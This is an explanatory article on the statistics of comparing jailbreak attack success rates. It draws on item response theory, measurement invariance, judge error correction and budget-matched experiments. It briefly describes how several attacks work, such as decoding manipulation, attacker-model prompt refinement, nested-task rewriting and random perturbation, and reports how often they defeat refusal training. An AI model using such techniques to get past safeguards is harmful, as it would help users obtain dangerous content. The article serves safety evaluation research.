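# Whether attack success rates can be compared across models, benchmarks and prompt formats

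## Attack success rates and the language of test theory

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for harmful help, and researchers test that training with attacks, usually called jailbreaks, that prompt or configure a model so that it complies anyway. An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often an attack gets a model to comply with the harmful requests in a test. Some studies report the fraction of requests for which at least one response counts as a success, and others report the fraction of all attempts that succeed. Researchers use these rates to rank models by safety and attacks by strength, which assumes that the rates are comparable.

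Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, ran an attack that automatically searches for text to add to a request. It succeeded 31.8 percent of the time against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and 5.9 percent of the time against a version of the open model Zephyr 7B that the researchers had retrained to resist attacks. They had used this same attack in the retraining. Llama 2 7B Chat had the lower average rate across all the attacks in the study, so the 26-point gap mostly reflects how the two models respond to this one attack.

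Psychometrics, the science of measuring people's attributes through tests, has dealt with this kind of problem for a century. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that before test developers can claim that respondent A has lower science literacy than respondent B, they must show that the results reflect science literacy and not, say, mathematical ability or general intelligence. They must also show that the difference is systematic and not due to chance or irrelevant features of the respondents. Anyone who ranks models by ASR must likewise show that the results reflect readiness to refuse harmful requests and that the differences between models are systematic.

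### How testers produce a rate

A tester starts from a list of requests, each of which states a harmful goal in its plain form. A few collections recur throughout this literature:

- AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is a list of about 500 harmful instructions (later papers count 520).
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only, and a fixed procedure for attacking models and scoring the answers.
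- Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics and added a public archive of attack prompts.
- Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected 313 specific, answerable requests and a scoring method that rates how useful the answer would be to the attacker.
- Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combined five existing datasets, HarmBench among them, into one mean score on which higher is safer. The software underneath, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.

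These lists overlap, and they cover some harms more than others. JailbreakBench takes 18 of its 100 requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench, so nearly five percentage points of any model's AdvBench rate depend on that one subject.

The next element is the attack, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes as either a transformation of the plain request into a new prompt or a change to the model's configuration. Sending the request unaltered is the special case in which the transformation does nothing. Some attacks develop their prompts using the target model (the model under attack), while others develop them using a different model and then apply them to the target. This matters for comparison because an attack that adapts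 to its target gives each model different prompts. In the opening example, the requests and the search procedure were the same for both models, but the search found different text for each, so the two models were not given the same test.

The target model also has settings, including the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each next word) and the maximum length of the answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens, or word pieces, the model generates could shift a success rate by up to 30 percent when a simple text-matching rule did the scoring. Earlier papers had not agreed on a value, and HarmBench fixes the number at 512.

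A judge, commonly one of three automated types, then decides which responses are successes. Keyword matching searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts it as a success if there are none. A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples for this one task, such as the Llama 2 13B classifier in HarmBench. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model given the request, the response and written scoring instructions.

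Judges differ in what they treat as success as well as in how accurately they detect it. Under HarmBench's criteria a response succeeds if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the computer code it wrote would not run; Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its skill. Souly and colleagues wanted skill included. Their judge marks whether the model refused (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

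score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If a response does not refuse and gets the middle rating for specificity and the top rating for being convincing, it scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. An incoherent ramble that never refuses scores 0, though keyword matching would count it as a complete success.

Benchmarks often differ in their judges as well as their requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using the judge that each benchmark prescribes, such as keyword matching for AdvBench and a language model for HarmBench. A model's AdvBench and HarmBench rates therefore come from different requests and different judges.

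Last, the tester needs a rule that turns several attempts into one result per request. HarmBench's formula takes an average. For a behaviour y, an attack g and a target model f,

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y),

where x_1 to x_N are the attack's prompts, f_T(x_i) is the model's response of T tokens, and c is the classifier, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Many other studies count a request as lost if any one of K responses succeeds, K being the attempt budget. Suppose that an attack draws ten responses and one of them is harmful. The averaging rule gives that request 0.1 and the any-success rule gives it 1. When K is 1 the two rules agree.

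### Constructs, items and traits

Psychometricians call the attribute that a test is meant to measure its construct. An item is one question in the test, or one prompt in a safety benchmark. Nobody observes a construct directly, so the analyst infers each test-taker's position on it from the responses. That inferred position, the latent trait, is a statistical estimate and may not match the theoretical construct. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the two separate in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. Their candidate construct is a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating prompts. They ask whether a single statistical dimension, estimated from the table of which models passed which prompts, could represent it.

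They also adopt the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's demanding view of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Benchmark builders seem to rely instead on what Federiakin calls representativism, the view that a large enough set of questions represents an ability by covering its many aspects. He objects that an ability such as mathematical reasoning appears in endlessly many situations, so no list of questions can be shown to cover it.

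An ASR can be read as a summary or as a measurement. As a summary, it estimates how often an attack would succeed on requests like those in the list, and it is only as good as the list and the judge. This reading doesn't assume that the rate reflects a single trait of the model. As a measurement, the ASR places models on a scale of safety, and the statistical requirements below then apply. Most claims that one model is "safer" than another rely on reading the ASR as a measurement. Comparing ASRs as summaries supports a narrower conclusion, about one population of requests under one kind of attack, and even that requires the two rates to estimate the same quantity.

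Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a personality or intelligence test calibrated on people loses its meaning when a language model takes it. This objection applies less directly to safety benchmarks, which were written for models. But a prompt that separates safe from unsafe models in one population of models may not do so in another, and Sühr and colleagues extend their argument to comparisons between models. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, add that models' sensitivity to wording, settings and context challenges the usual assumption of a stable trait. They use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming anything about an inner state, and that definition is enough here.

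### The two-parameter logistic model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict each response from the test-taker's trait and the properties of the item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat language models as test-takers, prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers. They use the two-parameter logistic model:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's latent trait. A higher θ means a safer model, so the attack success rate, which is 1 − P(safe) for a single attempt, falls as θ rises. The item has two parameters, difficulty (b) and discrimination (a). Difficulty is the value of θ at which a safe response and an unsafe one are equally likely. A difficult item is one on which it is hard for the model to stay safe, so an attack that works well makes an item more difficult. Discrimination sets how steeply the probability of a safe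 response climbs around b. An item with a large a separates models just below b from models just above it, while an item whose a is near zero hardly distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

Let a = 1.5, b = 0 and θ = 1. Then P(safe) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82, and the attacker succeeds with probability 0.18. For a less safe model with θ = 0, that probability is 0.50, so a one-unit difference in θ changes the success rate on this item by 32 points. On a much easier item, with b = −3 and the same a, the success probabilities are 0.002 and 0.011, a difference of less than one point. The gap between two success rates thus depends on the prompts as much as on the models. In the HELM Safety data that Stewart and colleagues analysed, models passed between 92 and 94 percent of the items on average in three of the harmful-request datasets, against 67 percent for HarmBench. HarmBench was the only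 one with enough variation to analyse item by item.

θ has no natural zero or unit. Analysts commonly set its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in some reference group, so θ = 1 means "one standard deviation safer than the average of this pool of models". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took one response per prompt at zero temperature, where a model has little room to vary its answer, so P(safe) is best understood as the share of models at a given θ that would respond safely. When items differ in discrimination (a), the raw rate alone does not determine θ, because a plain ASR gives every item the same weight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within every one of their eight benchmarks.

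If a is positive in the formula, a higher θ raises the chance of a safe response on every item. If two models share one trait scale and the same item parameters, their order can then change from one set of prompts to another only by chance. Published scores do show such changes. Kaiyom and colleagues scored nine models, most of them released in 2024, on plain HarmBench prompts and again on prompts that an automated attack had altered in advance. On their scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 and GPT-4o mini 0.849 on the plain prompts. On the altered prompts, Haiku scored 0.625 and GPT-4o mini 0.765. Chance could produce a small reversal, but here the difference between the two models shifted by about 0.20. Either refusing plain requests and resisting the attack are partly separate traits, or the altered prompts did not work in the same way for the two models.

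### Measurement invariance

The idea that items should work in the same way for everyone has an exact form. It goes back to Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*. A score X is measurement invariant if

F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait),

where F is the distribution of scores. Once the trait is known, the group adds no further information about the score. If the condition fails, then, as Hirschfeld and von Brachel, in *Multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis*, put it, a difference between two groups' average scores may come from the construct or from a different relation between construct and score. The averages alone cannot settle which.

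For language models, the groups might be developers, model generations, or open and closed models. The definition can also be extended to prompt formats, although a format is not a group of test-takers. Wu, Li and Zumbo apply the idea in *Measurement Invariance* to the same respondents on different occasions, and testing one model under two formats has the same structure.

X is the score after judging, so the judge can break invariance even when the models behave identically. Chouldechova and colleagues relay a case in which two different judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. An equally safe model from another developer would have received a lower attack success rate.

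Full invariance is a lot to ask, and researchers test for it in stages. The stages are easiest to see when the score on item i is a straight-line function of the trait ξ:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

The loading λ_i measures how strongly the item's score depends on the trait, the intercept α_i is the expected score when the trait is zero, and ε_i is noise. *Scale length does matter* (D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues, 2021) describes the sequence.

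*Configural invariance* requires the same number of traits in each group, with the same items measuring each trait. It does not alone permit numerical comparison. This requirement fails if one developer's models have a single tendency to refuse, while another's have one tendency for direct requests and a separate one for requests buried in long documents. A single score then does not mean the same thing for both developers' models.

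*Metric invariance* also requires equal loadings, so that one unit of the trait moves the scores equally in every group. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of survey data, says that researchers may then compare relationships across groups, such as covariances and regression slopes. Suppose a judge mistakes one developer's wordy refusals for compliance, adding about four percentage points to each of that developer's rates. Researchers could still compare how much a round of safety training improved that developer's models and a rival's, but they could not tell from the rates whose models are safer.

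*Scalar invariance* also requires equal intercepts. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*, a clinical study, gives it as the minimum requirement for comparing groups' average traits. A safety ranking makes this kind of comparison, so it needs scalar invariance.

*Strict invariance* also requires equal amounts of noise in each group, and psychometricians disagree about whether it is needed. Meredith argued that fairness in hiring and admissions requires it, and Wu and colleagues call it necessary for comparing constructs at all. D'Urso and colleagues note that many researchers don't test for it because average traits can be compared without it. Those who require it have a point when it comes to attack success rates, because responses are usually scored pass or fail. In the IRT version of the model that D'Urso and colleagues use, an item's discrimination is its loading divided by the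 standard deviation of its noise. Doubling that standard deviation in one group halves the discrimination, which changes the chance of a safe response at nearly every level of the trait. Comparing raw rates in the logistic model therefore requires the same a and b in both groups.

### Differential item functioning and equating

Invariance can fail on a few items and hold on the rest of the test. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers from two groups have the same trait level but different chances of passing it, as when a mathematics question about cricket scores favours pupils who know the game over equally able pupils who do not. The DIF is uniform if the item is harder for one group at every trait level, and non-uniform if the size or direction of the gap depends on the level.

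In the logistic model, DIF is uniform when only b differs between the groups and non-uniform when a differs. For example, the earlier item with a = 1.5 and b = 0 might have b = 1 for a second developer's models. At θ = 1, the first developer's models would then respond safely with probability 0.82 and the second's with probability 0.50, although the two sets are equally safe by assumption.

A difference between group averages is not itself DIF. If one developer's models are safer overall, they will pass most items more often, even if every item works perfectly. Stewart and colleagues state that such overall differences do not count as differential functioning, and that the comparison has to be between models matched on the trait. DIF can also be present when two groups have identical average rates, because items that favour one group can offset items that favour the other.

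An item can show DIF without being biased. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning*, a study of a postgraduate admission test in Saudi Arabia, treats DIF as necessary but not sufficient for calling an item biased, because bias also requires an explanation of why the item behaves as it does. If a chemistry prompt shows DIF between two developers' models, the statistic cannot show which of two explanations is right. One developer may have trained its models with special care on chemical weapons, in which case the item reflects a real difference in safety that the overall trait misses. Or the judge may misread the style in which one developer's models answer.

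DIF concerns different groups taking the same items. AdvBench and HarmBench raise the reverse problem because they test the same models on different items. Equating converts scores on one test to the scale of another so that the scores are interchangeable. For example, an examination board might work out which mark on a harder autumn paper corresponds to 60 on the spring paper. Linking is a broader term for any method of relating scores on two tests, whether or not it makes them interchangeable.

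Both need an anchor, which is a set of items or test-takers common to the two tests and assumed to be stable. The requests that JailbreakBench borrowed from AdvBench could serve as one if the attack, settings and judge stayed the same. So could any group of models tested on both benchmarks. Invariance testing also relies on anchors. D'Urso and colleagues describe how analysts align the trait scales of two groups by fixing a few items that they assume work equally in both. If those items have DIF, the error passes into the scale and then into the comparison of every other item.

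## The formal argument: when two rates estimate the same thing

There has to be a reason to compare two scores before anyone tests them for invariance or converts one to the other's scale. Chouldechova and colleagues look for that reason in the quantity that each attack success rate estimates. They start from an imaginary clinical trial in which 65 percent of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 percent of those on the standard one. That comparison is certainly true of the patients in the trial, but a doctor wants to know about future patients, and for them the two percentages are only estimates. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand, which here is the three-year survival rate among all such patients.

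Suppose the researchers had instead compared three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Under any treatment, at least as many patients are alive after two years as after three, so the comparison would favor the new treatment. Enrolling more patients would not fix this, because the comparison would be unfair even if both figures were exact. Chouldechova and colleagues write that no reasonable medical study would do this, but they find that jailbreak studies often do something equivalent.

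### What an attack success rate estimates

In their framework, three choices define what a tester is trying to estimate:

- the success criteria, which settle what kinds of response really count as harmful;
- the distribution of requests, meaning the whole population of harmful goals that the tester cares about;
- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows, how much the attacker can spend and whether the attack may adapt to the target model.

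A rule for combining attempts then turns these choices into a single probability, α (alpha), the chance that the attacker achieves a goal drawn from that population. The attack success rate estimates α. In practice, the tester uses a fallible judge in place of the success criteria and a finite list of requests in place of the population.

The rule for combining results can change the attack success rate a great deal. Suppose an attacker has two prompt templates, each of which works on a different half of the requests. The success rate is 100 percent if the attacker may try both templates on every request, but 50 percent if the attacker must use the same template throughout. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers use the name "Top-1" for both calculations.

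They give two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that comparing the two estimands would support the claim at issue. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each rate validly measures its own estimand.

Coherence can fail even if the measurement is perfect. Researchers often compare a model's rates across subjects, for example adult content and hate speech, and conclude that the model is weaker on one of them. But nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests, so the gap may only show that one set was harder. The comparison makes sense if each population consists of the harmful requests that users of a deployed system send. The operator then learns which kind of harm users obtain more often per request, though not whether the model is inherently weaker on that subject. Coherence also fails when the success criteria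 have little to do with safety. The paper's deliberately absurd example is a rule that any response containing the word "hibiscus" is harmful. Even if a judge applied this rule perfectly, the rates would be worthless.

Validity fails when the list of requests or the judge poorly represents what the tester means to measure. Some lists, for instance, include "harmful" requests that a model can answer without breaking any rule. Using an identical procedure on both models does not guarantee a valid comparison. If one developer's training data included the benchmark, the procedure no longer tests that developer's model in the same way. An identical procedure is also not always necessary. Measuring toxic speech in a system deployed in Canada requires one definition of toxicity but different procedures for English and French.

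### The number of attempts

Suppose that an attack on a particular request succeeds with probability p each time, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) work this out for p = 0.01 in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The chance of success is 1 percent with one attempt and about 60 percent with 90, although each attempt is no more likely to succeed. They add that the formula may not describe attacks that learn from earlier attempts. Attacks with the same number of attempts may also differ in effort, since some do a lot of computation before they send anything to the target model.

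A benchmark contains many requests, and p differs between them. The rate for the whole list is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over the requests, which usually differs from the formula's value at the average p. Suppose Model A has p = 0.2 on every request, while Model B always complies with a fifth of the requests (p = 1) and never with the rest (p = 0).

| How a request counts | Model A | Model B |
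|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Average over ten attempts | 20% | 20% |
| At least one success in ten | 89% | 20% |
| Ten successes in ten | about 0% | 20% |

With one attempt, the models tie. With ten attempts and the any-success rule, A's expected rate rises to 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89, while B's is unchanged. The last row is an extreme version of a stricter kind of rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of chance in jailbreak results, reports that the rate can fall sharply as the number of evaluations per prompt rises, because prompts that worked only by luck drop out. Under that kind of rule, B looks more dangerous than A.

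The curve 1 − (1 − p)^K flattens as p rises, so for a given average p the any-success rate is highest when all requests share the same p, as in model A, and lowest when every p is 0 or 1, as in model B. A model that scores 20 percent with one attempt could therefore score anything from 20 to 89 percent with ten. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. With parameters 0.2 and 0.8, the average is again 0.2, but about half of the requests have a p below 0.05. The any-success rate is then 46 percent for ten attempts and 66 percent for a hundred, compared with practically 100 percent for model A after a hundred attempts.

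Whether A or B is safer depends on the attacker. An attacker with one try has the same odds against both, but one who can keep trying will get nearly everything out of A and only a fifth of it out of B. A table of one-attempt rates can't show this difference, no matter how accurate the judge is or how long the list is.

### Errors made by the judge

Suppose now that the estimands do match: two models, the same requests, one attempt each. The judge can still spoil the comparison. Let α be the true share of successful attacks. The judge marks a real success as a success with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and marks a real failure as a success with probability FPR (the false positive rate). Real successes contribute TPR × α to the expected rate and real failures contribute FPR × (1 − α), so

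E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where E means the average over many repetitions of the test.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, here called C and D. Both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge correctly labels 80 percent of each model's responses. Yet the expected attack success rate based on the judge's labels is 0.46 for C and 0.60 for D.

When half of all attacks really succeed, the expected measured rate is the average of TPR and FPR, so for C the two add up to 0.92. The judge's accuracy of 0.80 is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so TPR exceeds FPR by 0.60. C therefore has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and the same steps give 0.90 and 0.30 for D. In 100 responses from C, the judge counts 38 of the 50 real successes and 8 of the 50 failures as successes, for a total of 46. In 100 responses from D, it counts 45 real successes and 15 failures,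 for a total of 60. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model, so checking only its overall accuracy would not reveal that most of the mistakes are missed successes for C and false alarms for D.

The direction of the bias depends on the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that false alarms and missed successes cancel at only one true rate, α = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). The observed rate is too high on average when the true rate is below that point, and too low when it is above. The point is 0.40 for C's error rates and 0.75 for D's, which the paper also uses in an example about judging whether answers are correct. A true rate of 0.5 lies between the two, so the judge understates C's rate and overstates D's.

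False positives matter most for well-defended models. If D never complied, its expected rate would still be 0.30. Repeated attempts make this worse because each extra response is another chance for a false positive. If false positives were independent, a model that never complied would score 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 percent, with ten attempts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to validate the whole procedure, including the selection among responses, and not only the judge's verdicts on single responses.

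Anyone who knows the error rates can undo the bias by solving the equation for α:

α = (E(ASR) − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For C this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5, and for D (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5. The correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 epidemiology paper on estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The correction is unreliable when TPR is close to FPR and undefined when they are equal. If they are equal, the judge marks the same share of responses as successes whatever the model did, so the observed rate carries no information about α and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies errors. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler,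 2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)².

The correction also needs the right error rates for each model, so people have to label some of each model's responses. Reusing one model's error rates for another can make the estimate worse. With C's error rates, D's observed 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.73, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Fiedler found the same problem in real data, though on a test of biology knowledge rather than safety. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower under one judge's raw verdicts and 33 points lower after a correction with shared error rates.

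Fiedler proposes comparing TPR − FPR between models as a warning sign. This would have caught the biology case, where the judge was far worse at assessing Gemma. It would miss C and D, because TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both. Fiedler calls the check necessary but not sufficient, and C and D are a reason to report TPR and FPR separately for each model.

### Sampling error

A finite list of requests adds sampling error to these biases, which would remain even if the list were endless. For an observed rate r on N requests with one attempt each, the usual standard error is √(r(1 − r)/N), and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With r = 0.60 and N = 100, the standard error is 0.049 and the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.70.

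Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to this textbook interval for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here gives 0.50 to 0.69. The choice makes little difference for rates in the middle of the range but a good deal for rates near 0 or 1, and the safest models have rates near 0. If no attack out of 100 succeeds, the textbook interval has zero width, which implies certainty that the true rate is zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7 percent.

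On 100 requests, C's Wilson interval would be 0.37 to 0.56 and D's 0.50 to 0.69. These overlap, so a careful reader might suspend judgement. On 10,000 requests, the intervals would shrink to about 0.45 to 0.47 and 0.59 to 0.61. The test would then appear to give strong evidence of a difference between two equally safe models.

Correcting for the judge's errors removes the bias but widens the confidence interval. Suppose people have labelled 100 real successes and 100 real failures from D. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the corrected estimate from a 100-request test is 0.50 ± 0.18, nearly twice the margin of the uncorrected rate. A typical jailbreak benchmark is too small to distinguish similar models after this correction.

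The uncertainty in a rate also depends on the estimand. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar ones. Model B from the earlier example gives the same result every time on any fixed list, so its rate on that list has no sampling error. But as an estimate for the wider population of requests, a score of 20 percent on 100 requests is uncertain by about eight points either way. Two models can therefore differ clearly on one list without good evidence that they differ beyond it.

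### Order, difference and level

How much these problems matter depends on how strong the claim is. The weakest kind of claim is about order, for instance that one model is easier to attack than another. A stronger kind is about the size of a difference, for instance that a new defence lowers the success rate by 20 points. The strongest is about the success rate itself, as when a company promises that fewer than 5 percent of attacks will succeed.

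Suppose two models have true rates of 0.10 and 0.30, and a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on both. By the judge equation, the expected rates are 0.36 and 0.48. The order is right, but both rates are far too high, and the difference is 12 points instead of 20 because the judge shrinks every difference by the factor TPR − FPR. A mediocre judge can therefore rank models correctly, on average, as long as its TPR exceeds its FPR and both are the same for every model. A tester must know TPR − FPR to recover the size of a difference, and both TPR and FPR to recover a level. When error rates differ between models, even the order can be wrong. With the error rates from the earlier example, C's true rate would have to exceed D's by over 23 points before its expected rate was higher.

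Image recognition offers some evidence that rankings are more stable than absolute scores in practice too. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, review ImageNet, a benchmark in which models label photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models scored about 11 to 14 percent lower, but their ranking did not change. When other researchers allowed several correct labels per picture, the gains from one model to another shrank. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the evidence supports inferences from rankings much better than from absolute scores.

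This suggests an objection to the two-part condition. Chouldechova and colleagues say only that it is sufficient for a meaningful comparison, so a comparison that fails it may still have some value. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise say that weaker conditions may sometimes replace the ones they propose for benchmarks. An earlier workshop paper from Chouldechova's group, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), argued more strongly that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper argues only that such comparisons often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them.

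The milder position is right, because two rates can sometimes be ranked even when their estimands differ. Suppose the mismatch in the trial instead works against the new treatment, and its three-year survival still exceeds two-year survival under the old one. Survival can only fall with time, so the new treatment has higher survival at both two and three years. The same reasoning applies to attack success rates. Suppose one attack succeeds on 30 percent of requests with a single attempt and a rival succeeds on 20 percent with ten, against the same model and with a reliable judge. The first attack's rate with ten attempts cannot be below 30 percent, and the rival's rate with one cannot be above 20, so the first attack is stronger at both budgets.

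A ranking of models also holds if the measured quantity and the quantity of interest rise and fall together across the models. If every request to a given model had the same p, the model with the higher one-attempt rate would have the higher rate at every K. But this is not guaranteed. Models A and B have the same rate with one attempt and differ by 69 points with ten. If B complied with a quarter of the requests instead of a fifth, it would have a higher rate than A with one attempt, 25 percent to 20, but a lower rate with two, 25 percent to 36. Feng and colleagues observed a reversal of this kind between two real attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth.

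So the objection is logically valid but of little help in reading a published table. Anyone who relies on a mismatched comparison has to establish whether the two quantities move together for the models and requests at hand. Results for each request would help, because they show how p is spread. A very large gap between the models would also help. A model with a one-attempt rate of 5 percent can reach at most 40 percent with ten independent attempts, so a second model that exceeds 40 percent with one attempt is certain to have the higher rate whether both get one attempt or ten, but competing models seldom differ by that much.

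Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, from this criticism when it only looks for examples of failure and doesn't try to measure how common they are. A single harmful response, once a person has confirmed it, proves that the model can produce it, however many attempts it took.

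## Experiments that change the number of attempts and the attack settings

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed an attack that changes how the target model picks its words but leaves the request unchanged. They reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for an established attack that searches for text to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the two rates were obtained. The new attack drew 392 responses to each request, eight from each of 49 decoding settings (temperature and similar controls). A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. The older attack ran 500 steps of search but drew only one response per request for the judge, using the final prompt.

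An attack that has only a slight chance of working on most requests would score highly with 392 tries but close to zero with one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would use 392 of the 500 prompts that the search attack produced during its run and count the attack as successful on a request if any of them worked.

### Repetition and temperature

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 to separate the effect of the decoding settings from that of repetition. They used the same 100 requests and sampled 49 responses to each request in each of the 49 settings. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, since the original study had stopped at 1.0.

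For the 13B model, the success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 in most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. Most of the apparent gain from changing the settings therefore came from counting a request as a success if any of its responses succeeded. This explanation fits the 7B model less well, because its single-response success rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

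The two rates can diverge because temperature changes how the chance of success is spread over the requests. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancel in the average, but not when one success in 49 attempts is enough. A request whose chance per attempt rises from 0 to 0.05 will succeed at least once 92 percent of the time, while one whose chance falls from 0.9 to 0.6 will still almost always succeed at least once.

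Plain requests can often succeed without a jailbreak if they are repeated enough times. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request for the attacks but only one for the plain requests. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests scored 0.31, the best attack scored 0.88, and most of the other attacks scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83 percent of them succeeded at least once.

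The 0.83 is not a good estimate of how readily Llama 2 gives harmful help. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original study, and for this part of their argument they assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. In practice, false positives would build up over 50 attempts. The list of requests is also doubtful, because they found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of its ten requests about political activities. But the result shows that a new attack should beat repeated plain requests, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, before anyone credits its method.

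### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 published attacks the same maximum number of calls to the target model. They counted every response from the target as one call, including refusals and responses that the attack uses only to prepare. They scored by the any-success rule, and stopped an attack on a request at its first success or when the calls ran out. They tested five target models at temperature 0 on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, with Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the judge. Three of the attacks work through a short list of fixed templates. One, Best-of-N, keeps making small random changes to the request. In the other seven, a second language model, the attacker model, writes the prompts.

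In an attack called TAP, an attacker model develops several lines of prompts and drops the weak ones. Against Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, TAP succeeded on 60.5 percent of requests with five calls, compared with 43.5 percent for Best-of-N. With 100 calls, TAP reached 91.5 percent and Best-of-N reached 96.0 percent. The gap was 34 of 200 requests with five calls and nine with 100. He and colleagues warn against treating small gaps at one budget as proof of a ranking, so the safest conclusion is that TAP starts well ahead and loses its lead as the number of calls grows.

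The averages over all five models on JailbreakBench show larger changes. These are success rates in percent for five of the attacks:

| Calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| 30 | 97.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 54.4 |

He and colleagues ranked eight attacks in this way. PAIR, in which the attacker model revises one prompt after each refusal, came last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. It was slightly ahead of Best-of-N at five calls but 24 points behind it at 100. ReNeLLM, whose attacker model rewrites the request and places it inside another task, came first at every call budget.

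Attacks can sometimes be compared even when they are allowed different numbers of calls. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, had an average success rate of 90.7 percent on HarmBench with at most eight calls, while Best-of-N averaged 81.3 percent with up to 100. Extra calls cannot lower a success rate, so CodeAttack would still have the higher average if it were also allowed 100 calls.

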